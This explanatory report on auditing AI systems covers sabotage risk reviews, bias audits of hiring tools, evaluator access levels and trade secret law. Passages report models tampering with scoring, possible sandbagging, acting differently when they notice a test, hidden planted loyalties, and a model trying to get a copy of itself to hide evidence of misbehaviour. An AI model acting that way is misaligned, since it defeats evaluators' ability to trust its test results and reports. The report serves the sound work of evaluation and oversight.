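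*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, defined as actions a model takes against its developer's intentions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an external one by METR.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what the reviewers saw: the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, samples of test data, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's autonomy. They interviewed key employees and asked, among other things, whether anyone at the company had raised a whistleblowing complaint about the report. At the start, they sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, but they couldn't publish the answers.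 For the models' abilities, they used measurements METR had made earlier for other purposes. METR therefore examined Anthropic's written argument about two models and judged whether the information was adequate, whether the reasoning held, and whether METR agreed.

METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a lot of "instinctual" reasoning towards bad goals without writing it down, and Anthropic's tests might then not reveal it. METR thought this was unlikely in a model this limited.

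Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. The company had removed details of how it filters data and trains models, and METR found the removals justified and accurately marked. This helps outsiders, who otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a bad result. METR's own conclusions depended on some of the redacted evidence about how Opus 4 differed from earlier models, so it asked for a summary of that evidence, and Anthropic added details to the public version.

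METR's review and Anthropic's report both changed during the process. An earlier draft of the review raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version raises 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR attributes much of the difference to improvements in Anthropic's report, which is a good outcome. Readers can't rule out that some objections were softened for worse reasons, but they know to consider this only because METR disclosed the earlier count. METR also had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust, and its methods would not have held up against a developer determined to mislead it. These limits match those of level 1 in the table.

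The disagreements had grown by the time of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerns Claude Opus 4.6. METR still accepted that the risk was very low, but said it was "uncertain" whether the model could hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also objected that the main evidence for a limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees. METR based part of its confidence in the low risk on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident.

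In this second review, private correspondence with Anthropic changed several of METR's judgments, easing some concerns and raising others. Anthropic disclosed that an automated scan of its training environments for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4% of them. Its staff had done a basic check of those environments themselves, and METR downgraded its objection. Anthropic also disclosed faults in an experiment on covert sabotage, which meant the model was probably less capable of it than reported. METR was slightly reassured about sabotage but slightly more worried that other experiments contained undetected errors. The risk report includes neither disclosure, and METR did not assess whether it should have. In a post accompanying its reviews of two successive versions of the report, METR (2026) promised another review if the public text changed in ways that mattered to its opinions.

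No auditor appears to have published a level 2 audit by December 2026, although Brundage and colleagues expected such audits to become feasible by the middle of the year. Brundage founded an institute, AVERI, to promote this kind of work, and *The Launch of AVERI* mentions its plans for pilot audits. METR's exercise with four companies in February and March probably came nearest, because it covered internal models at several developers. But METR did not design the exercise to hold companies to account. METR mentioned redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and some supporting detail was removed without a note. A level 2 audit would require auditors to work for months, repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the models they examined are the ones in use.

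### When the audit is right and the product is still wrong

An auditor can get everything in an audit right and still mislead the product's users. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part as if it were the whole.

The auditor may have tested a better-behaved version than the one the buyer will use. A developer of general models keeps many versions, including previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. If the auditor tested the flagship chatbot and a hospital's vendor uses an adapted version with fewer safeguards, the favourable result doesn't cover the product the hospital is buying. This can happen without any cheating, because auditors easily drift towards whatever is simplest to examine.

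The product's settings may also have changed since the audit. Suppose an auditor tests a vendor's patient chatbot in March. In May the vendor connects it to medical records, relaxes a filter and sends some of the questions to a cheaper model. The product has the same name, and perhaps the same main model, but the audit no longer describes it. A level 2 auditor checks for this by comparing the statistical signature of the outputs from the model in use with that of the model under audit. A buyer can use a cruder check, such as saving the product's answers to a few hundred fixed test cases and rerunning the cases after every update. Changed answers are a reason to ask whether the audit still applies, though they don't prove that the product has become worse.

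A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe on its own. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may carry it out piece by piece in a program that chains many steps together. Conversely, a model that would be worrying alone may pose little risk in a system with strong controls. In security, an auditor may find the public interface well defended while the company stores the model's weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards the auditor examined.

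An auditor can reduce these errors by stating the limits of the conclusion. METR limited its review of Anthropic's claims about automated research to Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and noted that it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview. In the sabotage review, METR wanted Anthropic to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, because safeguards there might be weaker. Anyone relying on the review can check such conditions later, which takes much less work than a new audit.

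### When the audited company pays

Most auditors are hired by the companies they audit. An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a company that can choose its auditor will tend to avoid strict ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that audits can become rubber stamps, as they say happened in financial auditing before the 2008 crisis. An auditor that charges nothing still has a reason to be lenient, because it needs the company's goodwill to get access to the next model.

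The best evidence on what to do about this comes from factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits, and the plants used to choose and pay the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. For 233 of them, chosen at random, the researchers assigned auditors randomly, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had independent engineers repeat a random sample of the measurements (back-checks). In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. The other plants kept the old arrangement.

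Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in smoke, but 59% actually did. A suspicious number of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The same firms reported more honestly under the new system than the old, so the system mattered more than the character of the firms. Plants audited under the new system then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. The researchers changed all parts of the system at once, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed.

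The mechanism should carry over to AI, since an AI auditor who depends on the client has the same temptation, but some of the conditions in Gujarat don't. Pollution has a legal limit, and an engineer can return to the same chimney and measure again. Two competent auditors of a general model may disagree about which dangers to test and what counts as passing, so a back-check could reveal a difference of opinion rather than a lie. Gujarat also had a regulator that could punish plants, whereas many AI audits are voluntary, and a company assigned a strict auditor can decline the audit. Random assignment also needs a pool of interchangeable auditors, but Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff for safety evaluation of the most advanced AI, many of whom know one field, such as biology or deception.

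The paper discusses other sources of funding, including insurers, a regulator's fund and an industry levy, but recommends none without more research. It describes insurers as promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. Two of the paper's authors work for the company behind AIUC-1, which would benefit from insurer funding. The argument still has some force, but an insurer also earns more by certifying more customers.

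The Gujarat remedy would fit best for AI audits that consist of a fixed calculation someone else can repeat. New York City has required audits of that kind since 2023.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had a "bias audit" within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The auditor must be independent, but the employer hires them.

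The main measure in the audit is the impact ratio. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 60 men and 24 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 24/30, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

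For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, a few months after New York City began enforcing Local Law 144. They found audit reports from 18 employers and candidate notices from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and companies largely decide for themselves whether theirs do, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell a violation from an exemption, which is what the title *Null Compliance* refers to.

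Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list and some employers overwrote old audits with new ones.

Many of the audits contained little information about the employer that posted them. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer may post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Employers also choose their own cut-off scores, which can change who gets through. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data, and 16% of the reports did. At least one auditor made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, so those scores contained no information about the tool.

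Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, race or sex was unknown for some applicants, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible effect. If *s* of a group's *n* known applicants advanced and *x* applicants are unclassified, the group's true selection rate is between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). In the example above, if the sex of another 50 applicants were unknown, the women's rate could be anywhere from 24/150 to 74/150. With the men's rate held at 30%, the impact ratio could range from 0.53 to 1.64. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. This is an extreme case because it assigns all the missing people to one group. If the missing applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the share would be 28%.

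Even in the published figures, 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Yet one auditor said tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

The city was no better at spotting defective audits. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. City officials had not used their own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office. The department also could not rely on complaints to find violations, because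 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached it.

The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed to conduct interviews and see demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, more money and a data analysis division, and algorithmic decision-making is among its early priorities. Fines under Local Law 144 can reach $1,500 per violation per day. DLA Piper advises employers not to assume that an audit supplied by their vendor complies with the law.

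## Deciding how much access a claim needs

New York's bias auditors needed better data on applicants' race and sex, not access to the inner workings of any hiring tool. An evaluator who asks a provider for "deeper access" without specifying what kind may negotiate for months over a model's weights when a file of past decisions would have answered the question.

### Working back from the claim

To decide what access to ask for, an evaluator can restate the provider's claim in a form that could be proven false, list the ways it could be false, and then find the least access needed to detect each one.

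Suppose a vendor tells an employer that its hiring software "treats women fairly". A testable version of this claim is that version 4 of the software, at this employer's cut-off score, advances women at no less than 90% of the rate for men. The employer can check for several problems without access to the model's weights. The software might mark women down generally, which the employer can test with black-box access by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in details that reveal the applicant's sex. It might treat the vendor's test applicants equally but not this employer's, who may have different work histories. The employer can check this by running past applications it already holds through the software. The vendor might have tested version 3 instead, which its test report and release records would show. Recruiters might also overrule the software more often when it recommends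 a woman, which only the records of final decisions would show.

Another claim about the same software can require much more access. If the vendor says that the software "ignores sex and anything that stands in for it", equal selection rates don't prove it, because the software could penalise one stand-in for sex and reward another. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have undesirable biases in its reasoning. The evaluator would have to see which inputs the model uses and what it does with them. If the vendor says that everyone in the training data consented, the evaluator needs the consent records, because even the model's weights wouldn't show whether people consented.

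Asking for the least access that a claim needs also makes a refusal more informative. A provider may have good reasons to refuse a request for the weights, because deeper access brings security risks, but it has far fewer good reasons to refuse to run 500 test applications.

### How many clean tests a failure rate needs

Many claims are about how often a product fails. In principle, black-box access is enough to test these claims, but doing so can take an enormous number of tests.

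If a product fails at a true rate *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 2.996/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Pieces would therefore need about 300,000 tests without a failure to support its advertised rate of 1 in 100,000 for medical summaries. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n* and the number of tests needed to about 474,000.

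Published safety tests are far smaller than this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to eight sets of prompts that testers use to provoke harmful answers. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a model that answers all of them safely could still have a failure rate as high as 1 in 701. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would answer all 313 prompts in StrongREJECT safely 73% of the time. With millions of users, that rate could mean thousands of harmful answers a day. A provider that reports "no harmful outputs" could easily add the upper bound on the failure rate, since it only needs to know how many prompts it ran.

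The 3/*n* rule assumes that the test cases are a random sample of real use and that whoever marks them recognises failures. If a vendor tests its software on 300,000 summaries of routine check-ups, the result is little evidence of how the software will perform in intensive care. The rule is also unsuitable for deliberate attacks, because an attacker searches for an input that works instead of choosing inputs at random.

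More access can reduce the number of tests a claim needs. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), certifying a failure rate of one in a billion by testing alone takes about three billion clean runs. If someone with the source code can prove that the program is correct on 99% of cases, only the remaining 1% needs testing, which takes 30 million clean runs. This approach suits ordinary software much better than language models.

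For AI agents that work in many steps, starting tests partway through a task can reduce the number of runs needed to show that a harm is rare. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) builds on an old statistical method that estimates the chance of a rare event by multiplying the chances of passing each stage on the way to it. Suppose an agent must pass through three stages to cause a certain harm. To show with complete runs that this happens in fewer than 1 in a million tasks, a tester needs 3 million clean runs. If the tester can instead start the agent at each stage and show that it gets past that stage less than 1 time in 100, the three rates multiply to less than 1 in a million. This takes about 410 clean runs per stage for the same confidence. The tester needs a provider that will save and restore the agent's state, and the starting points must resemble situations the agent would really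 reach.

### The dispute over black-box access

Evaluators and companies argued for years about whether black-box access is enough, usually without specifying the purpose it had to serve. In 2021, while lobbying the European Union over the draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input/output auditing. Casper and colleagues quote this claim and call it unsubstantiated.

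"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits", a January 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues, gives several reasons why evaluators need to do more than query a model and see its outputs. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss rare failures and deliberately planted ones. They also can't examine a product's safety filters separately from the model behind them. And a developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying fault. White-box access, which includes the model's weights, helps with these problems, partly because it lets an evaluator fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to check for dormant harmful abilities. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, documents, training data and internal test results. A provider can grant either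 kind of access without the other.

Later in 2024, Cen and Alur argued in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the necessary minimum. The same training data and method can produce models that behave differently, so testing the finished model is the only way to learn what the product does. They compare black-box testing to crash-testing a car without inspecting its parts. The same tests can be used after the developer redesigns the model, and they reveal few trade secrets. Cen and Alur concede that black-box testing can't show what the developers intended, which matters in much of American law. Internal documents can also reveal the cause of a fault. Around 2017, for example, one formula in Facebook's News Feed gave emotional "reactions" five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally promoted posts that made people angry. An auditor who had seen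 the formula could have asked about it at the time.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because a minimum level of access can be necessary and still be insufficient. Neither paper measured how much an evaluator gains from each additional level of access.

### Trading access for data and computing power

Sarah Cen, Alur's co-author, has since helped measure this. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, November 2026) treats access as one of three resources. The others are data (the number of queries an auditor can make) and compute (the computational capacity of the auditor's own method).

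The researchers represent the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to answer the audit question from whatever the auditor can see. They choose an audit task, a measure of success, a probe design, and the amounts of each resource to compare. At the lowest level of access, the probe sees only the model's output. At higher levels, it also sees the model's numerical confidence in that output, and then the hidden layers (the stages of calculation between input and output), starting with the one nearest the output. The researchers train and test a probe at every combination, try different designs, and draw lines through the combinations that perform equally well. If many queries with little access work as well as few queries with deep access, an auditor can substitute one for the other.

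In the first task, the auditor estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The team trained 1,650 small models with different gaps and allowed between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. When the probe was fairly large, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and the main difficulty is seeing enough of them. Ordinary statistics also implies a need for many outputs, since an auditor needs about 850 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between selection rates of 30% and 24%. The benefit of compute may partly come from the method, since an auditor who subtracts one average from the other needs hardly any compute.

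In the second task, the developer may be cheating. The auditor sends a query and has to decide whether the model's answer is to that query or to a different input. Goyal and colleagues scored this with AUROC, another name for the AUC that Epic reported for its sepsis model. It measures how well the probe distinguishes false answers from honest ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. With outputs alone, the probes scored 0.50 regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, adding the model's numerical confidence raised the score by 0.08, the last hidden layer by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. The total was only about 0.69, although the average includes the auditors with the least data and the smallest probes.

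The probes judged each answer alone, but a real auditor without internal access can also catch this kind of cheating by sending the same queries through an ordinary customer's account and comparing the answers. Cen and Alur describe "sock puppet audits", in which auditors imitate users of an online platform for much the same purpose. If the provider doesn't know which customer is the auditor, it can't save its best answers for the audit.

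The third task is to detect lies by language models. The team used four open models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, and transcripts in which a model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to something it otherwise got right. The average AUROC was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, so an evaluator could ask for only one. Full access added 0.21 for a Mistral model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma, whose lies were easier to recognise from the text.

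These results hold only for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. On other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who seems dangerous, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. For one kind, detection was no better than chance on two of the models. Training on more transcripts often slightly worsened performance on unfamiliar lies, probably because the probe learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An evaluator looking for deception usually doesn't know what form it will take, so 0.67 is the more realistic figure.

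A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies. If 1 reply in 1,000 is a lie, about 98% of the replies it flags are honest.

The models in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, far fewer than real hiring software. The probes were simple, and a better method might achieve more with the same resources. But the charts of equal performance use the best of 64 runs at each combination, which makes the results look better than a typical run would. Goyal and colleagues say that three tasks can't represent all audits. Their work is a reasonable guide to which resource an evaluator should ask for first, but not to how many queries a particular audit needs.

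Two other experiments support the view that the value of internal access depends on what the evaluator is looking for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI investigator then had up to ten guesses to identify the behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat and 58.0% with its best tool, a black-box method in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the suspect model to continue. No white-box tool did as well, and one that pushed the model's activations towards honesty lowered the rate to 22.3%. The investigator often failed to use good evidence from a tool, so a more skilled one might get more out of white-box access. The best black-box tool also requires control over the raw text that reaches the model, which the buyer of a finished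 product seldom has.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) reports similar tests on medical models with planted biases. All three white-box tools helped uncover biases about race, but one made the auditor worse at uncovering biases about age.

### When the model may notice the test

All of these tests are harder to interpret if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 is an early example. According to the model's system card (OpenAI, 2025), METR worked for 15 days with access to some of OpenAI's internal results, and found that o3 succeeded half the time on tasks about an hour and a half long. The model tried to cheat in about 1% of attempts. On one task, which was to make a calculation run faster, it tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

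METR saw no sign of sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability) in o3's outputs, but said that sandbagging would not necessarily show there. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, quotes the report in which METR called the setup "not robust to sandbagging by the model". METR also said it lacked information about o3 that was important for interpreting the results. So it could not rule out that o3 was able to do more than it did in the tests.

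Fourteen months later, METR did have the raw reasoning text of GPT-5.6 Sol, but still couldn't produce a robust estimate because the model cheated so much. Excluding the cheating attempts gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Deeper access helped METR see how the model was behaving, but a usable measurement also requires tasks the model can't cheat on.

In May 2026 Apollo Research argued that evaluators now need white-box access because models recognise tests. Its best evidence is an experiment with o3, run jointly with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the model's reasoning text. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks. If a model can tell when someone is testing it, black-box results are no longer guaranteed to match its behaviour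 in practice, although Cen and Alur had written two years earlier that they were.

Apollo asks for raw reasoning text, permission to fine-tune, versions with fewer safeguards, and access to activations. It also wants outside evaluators to be able to suppress a model's awareness of tests by adjusting its activations, as some providers already can. Some independent evidence supports the request for fine-tuning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning drew out abilities that output tests had missed, although it sometimes improved honest models too.

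Apollo specialises in testing for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. Its argument also concerns "loss of control", in which nobody can stop an AI system, and doesn't apply in the same way to a hospital checking how often a product misreads X-rays. For loss of control, the case for access to reasoning text and the ability to edit it is strong, because the o3 experiment was impossible without them. The case for access to activations is weaker. Activations can reveal test awareness that doesn't appear in a model's text, but the results on unfamiliar lies suggest that evaluators can't yet use them to detect deception reliably.

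### Access levels for dangerous capabilities

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a set of access levels for testing models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Evaluators of general models who need more than black-box access can use these levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it. The levels describe what the evaluator receives, whereas AI Assurance Levels describe how confident an auditor can be in an audit's conclusion.

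| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, reasoning text, versions from different points in training, versions that don't refuse, safety filters on or off | Fine-tuning, output probabilities, control over how the model picks its words, the filters' responses | All activations, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets, full access to the filters |
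| Information | Standing instructions to the model, topics included in and excluded from training data, list and performance of safeguards, statements about internal tests | Methods of internal tests, settings in use, connections to tools and data | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
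| Suits | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in capability | Still larger jumps, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues call the first level black-box, although it includes reasoning text and special versions of the model that ordinary users don't get. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues match their three levels to the code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative". This is their own reading, and they expect the levels to change as practice does. They consider level 2 clearly within reach for the leading companies. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

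They also say that the model, the information and the time don't appear to be substitutes for one another. For example, some planted faults are very hard to find from outside, even with the whole training dataset. Yet they also suggest that output probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation, because the evaluator needs fewer queries to reach a precise result. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest that both claims can be right. More queries can replace access when measuring a fairness gap, but when catching substituted answers, they helped only probes that could see more than the model's output.

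A provider does not have to offer the same level in every row of the table. An evaluator checking the claim that a developer removed weapon-making instructions from its training data might want level 3 information about the data but only level 1 access to the model.

### When to ask for records

For some claims, the best evidence to request is records of what the product has already done, such as logs of its inputs and outputs in use and incident records describing what went wrong.

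Rare failures are the clearest case. Suppose a vendor's customers produce 2 million medical summaries a year and 1 in 100,000 has a severe error, or about 20 a year. Someone could read 20 incident reports in a day, while checking 300,000 test summaries would take the 25,000 hours mentioned earlier. But incident reports cover only the errors that somebody noticed. If staff notice one in five, the vendor has four reports, and the error rate appears to be a fifth of its true value. The evaluator therefore needs the total number of summaries and an estimate of the share of errors that staff catch. A hospital can get that estimate by having staff review made-up records with known errors. If customers have no way to report errors, a lack of reports is not evidence that errors are rare.

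Records are also better than tests when the claim is about what people do. If a vendor says that a doctor checks every summary, a log showing that doctors approved most of them within two seconds is strong evidence against the claim, and testing the model would not reveal this. New York's rules for hiring audits also allow test data only as a fallback to records.

For general models, incident records can reveal behaviour that a short test might never provoke. OpenAI told METR about incidents with GPT-5.6 Sol, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught these incidents, since this suggested that the company would also notice worse ones. But METR added that it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid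 detection.

Records can't show what a product would do in new circumstances. The three investigators who went to OpenAI's offices to examine the attack on Hugging Face could not query the main model involved, as Goyal and colleagues point out. They could establish much of what the agents had done, but they would have had to run the model to learn how readily it would do the same again.

### Common claims and the access they need

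The table applies the three steps to claims that evaluators often meet. Most of the substitutes give weaker evidence than the access they replace.

| Claim | Least access that tests it | What may substitute |
|---|---|---|
| "Severe errors occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 outputs" | Black-box access and about 300,000 clean, representative tests | Incident records, with the number of uses and the share of errors that staff notice |
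| "The tool selects men and women at similar rates" | Black-box access and several hundred or more applicants of known sex in each group | Logs of real decisions, which are better evidence if they are complete |
| "It will be as accurate at your hospital as in our study" | Black-box access and the hospital's own past cases with known outcomes | A trial period; results from similar hospitals |
| "The answers you tested are the ones customers get" | Internal activations, if the evaluator has only the provider's test channel | The same queries through an ordinary customer's account |
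| "The model cannot help with a cyberattack" | A version that doesn't refuse, its reasoning text, and preferably fine-tuning | More time and more skilled prompting, which can show that the claim is false but hardly that it is true |
| "The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it" | Reasoning text that the evaluator can edit, and activations; even these may not settle it | Monitoring records from real use |
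| "We had permission to use all our training data" | The data and the licences or consent forms | A promise in the contract to pay if the claim is false |
| "A doctor checks every output" | Logs of approvals and corrections, with times | Watching staff at work; interviews |
| "We know of no serious incidents" | Incident records and an account of how the provider detects incidents | Interviews with staff and other customers |

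## What the law makes a provider disclose and what it may keep secret

Providers often tell evaluators who ask for incident records, consent forms or test reports that these are trade secrets, and sometimes they are. But no office examines trade secrets the way patent offices examine inventions, so the claim is only the provider's opinion until somebody goes to court. An evaluator who knows the legal test can judge the claim. Even when it is correct, the provider can often show the secret to a few people without losing legal protection.

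### The test for a trade secret

The US federal Defend Trade Secrets Act sets two requirements for a trade secret. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means. California's definition is very similar, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains.

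The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 has much the same requirements. The information must be secret and have commercial value because it is secret, and its holder must take reasonable steps to protect it. Information counts as secret if people who normally work with such information don't generally know it and can't easily get it. A training method that every machine-learning engineer knows is therefore not a secret, even if hospitals don't know it.

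The second requirement, that the information be valuable because it is secret, excludes a lot of information. Suppose a vendor's X-ray software misses 8% of fractures. Publishing that figure might reduce the vendor's sales, but a competitor couldn't use it to build a better product. On an ordinary reading of either definition, the figure is not a trade secret. Courts have said little about AI error rates, though, so a vendor could still argue that it is one.

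Both legal systems also let people learn a secret by testing a product they have lawfully obtained, unless a contract forbids it. Black-box testing is therefore not in itself theft of a trade secret.

### Applying the test, from weights to incident records

The weights of a closed model are the clearest example of a trade secret. They are expensive to produce, a competitor who had them could run the model at once, and leading companies guard them closely. The weights of Llama 2 can't qualify as a trade secret because Meta let anyone download them.

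A training recipe (the methods, settings and mixture of data behind a model) usually qualifies as a trade secret too. Records of failed experiments can also qualify, since a competitor who read them would avoid repeating the failures. Trade secret law protects details much better than generalities. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) gives the example of a company with a new rule for filtering data. The company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing the rule.

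Data sources are harder to classify. A list of sources can be secret even if every source on it is public, because selecting them may have taken work. xAI argues in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that developers spend heavily to find good sources that their competitors aren't using. That is plausible for an archive nobody else has licensed, but hardly plausible for Wikipedia.

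A system prompt, the standing instructions a product gives its model, may or may not qualify as a trade secret. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI published those for its chatbot Grok in 2025, so neither company could now call them secret. A vendor that has built its product on someone else's model has more to lose from disclosure, because the prompt may be a large part of what it made. Users can sometimes trick a product into revealing its prompt, and the law is unsettled on whether that is a proper way to obtain it.

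Test results can be trade secrets if a competitor could reuse them. The US Supreme Court's leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), concerned health and safety data on pesticides. The data had cost Monsanto more than $23 million, and competitors could have relied on them to get their own products approved. Competitors can rarely reuse AI test results this way, because they can't learn much about one model's error rate from another's. There is more reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers can train models on published questions, which makes the test unreliable.

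The number, dates and severity of incidents would rarely help a competitor. An engineer's account of the cause might, if it describes the product's design. Incident records may also contain patients' details or describe an attack that still works. A provider has good reason to redact these, but it should cite privacy or security rather than trade secrecy.

### Why confidential disclosure can preserve a secret

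Publishing a trade secret ends the owner's property right in it. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court applied the same rule to an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to protect it. Protection can survive if the recipients do have that duty. Companies routinely share secrets with employees, suppliers and investors on these terms, and written promises of confidentiality are among the "reasonable measures" that courts look for.

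Confidential disclosure still carries some risk. If a recipient leaks the information, the provider can sue, but damages may not make up for the loss once competitors know the secret. The risk grows with the number of recipients, so a provider can reasonably ask to limit access to a few named people. It may also hesitate to send documents to a public hospital, which may have to answer requests under freedom-of-information law. Such laws usually have an exception for trade secrets, but the provider depends on the hospital to apply it.

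Trade secrecy is therefore a reason for a provider not to publish information, but the provider needs a further reason to withhold it from a named expert who is bound by a duty of confidence.

### What California's AB 2013 asks for

California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish information about their training data, with no exception for trade secrets. It applies to anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system that is publicly available to Californians. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the statute has no minimum company size and no general exemption for models with downloadable weights. It covers releases since January 2022 and exempts only a few security, aviation and military systems.

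Each developer must post a "high-level summary" of its training data on its website. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the 12 topics. The developer must cover:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
- how many data points they contain, for which ranges are allowed, and of what types;
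- whether they include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- any cleaning or processing, and its purpose;
- when the data were collected and first used;
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that the state would probably enforce it through California's unfair competition law, and that the state Justice Department has requested money to do so.

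### xAI's property claim

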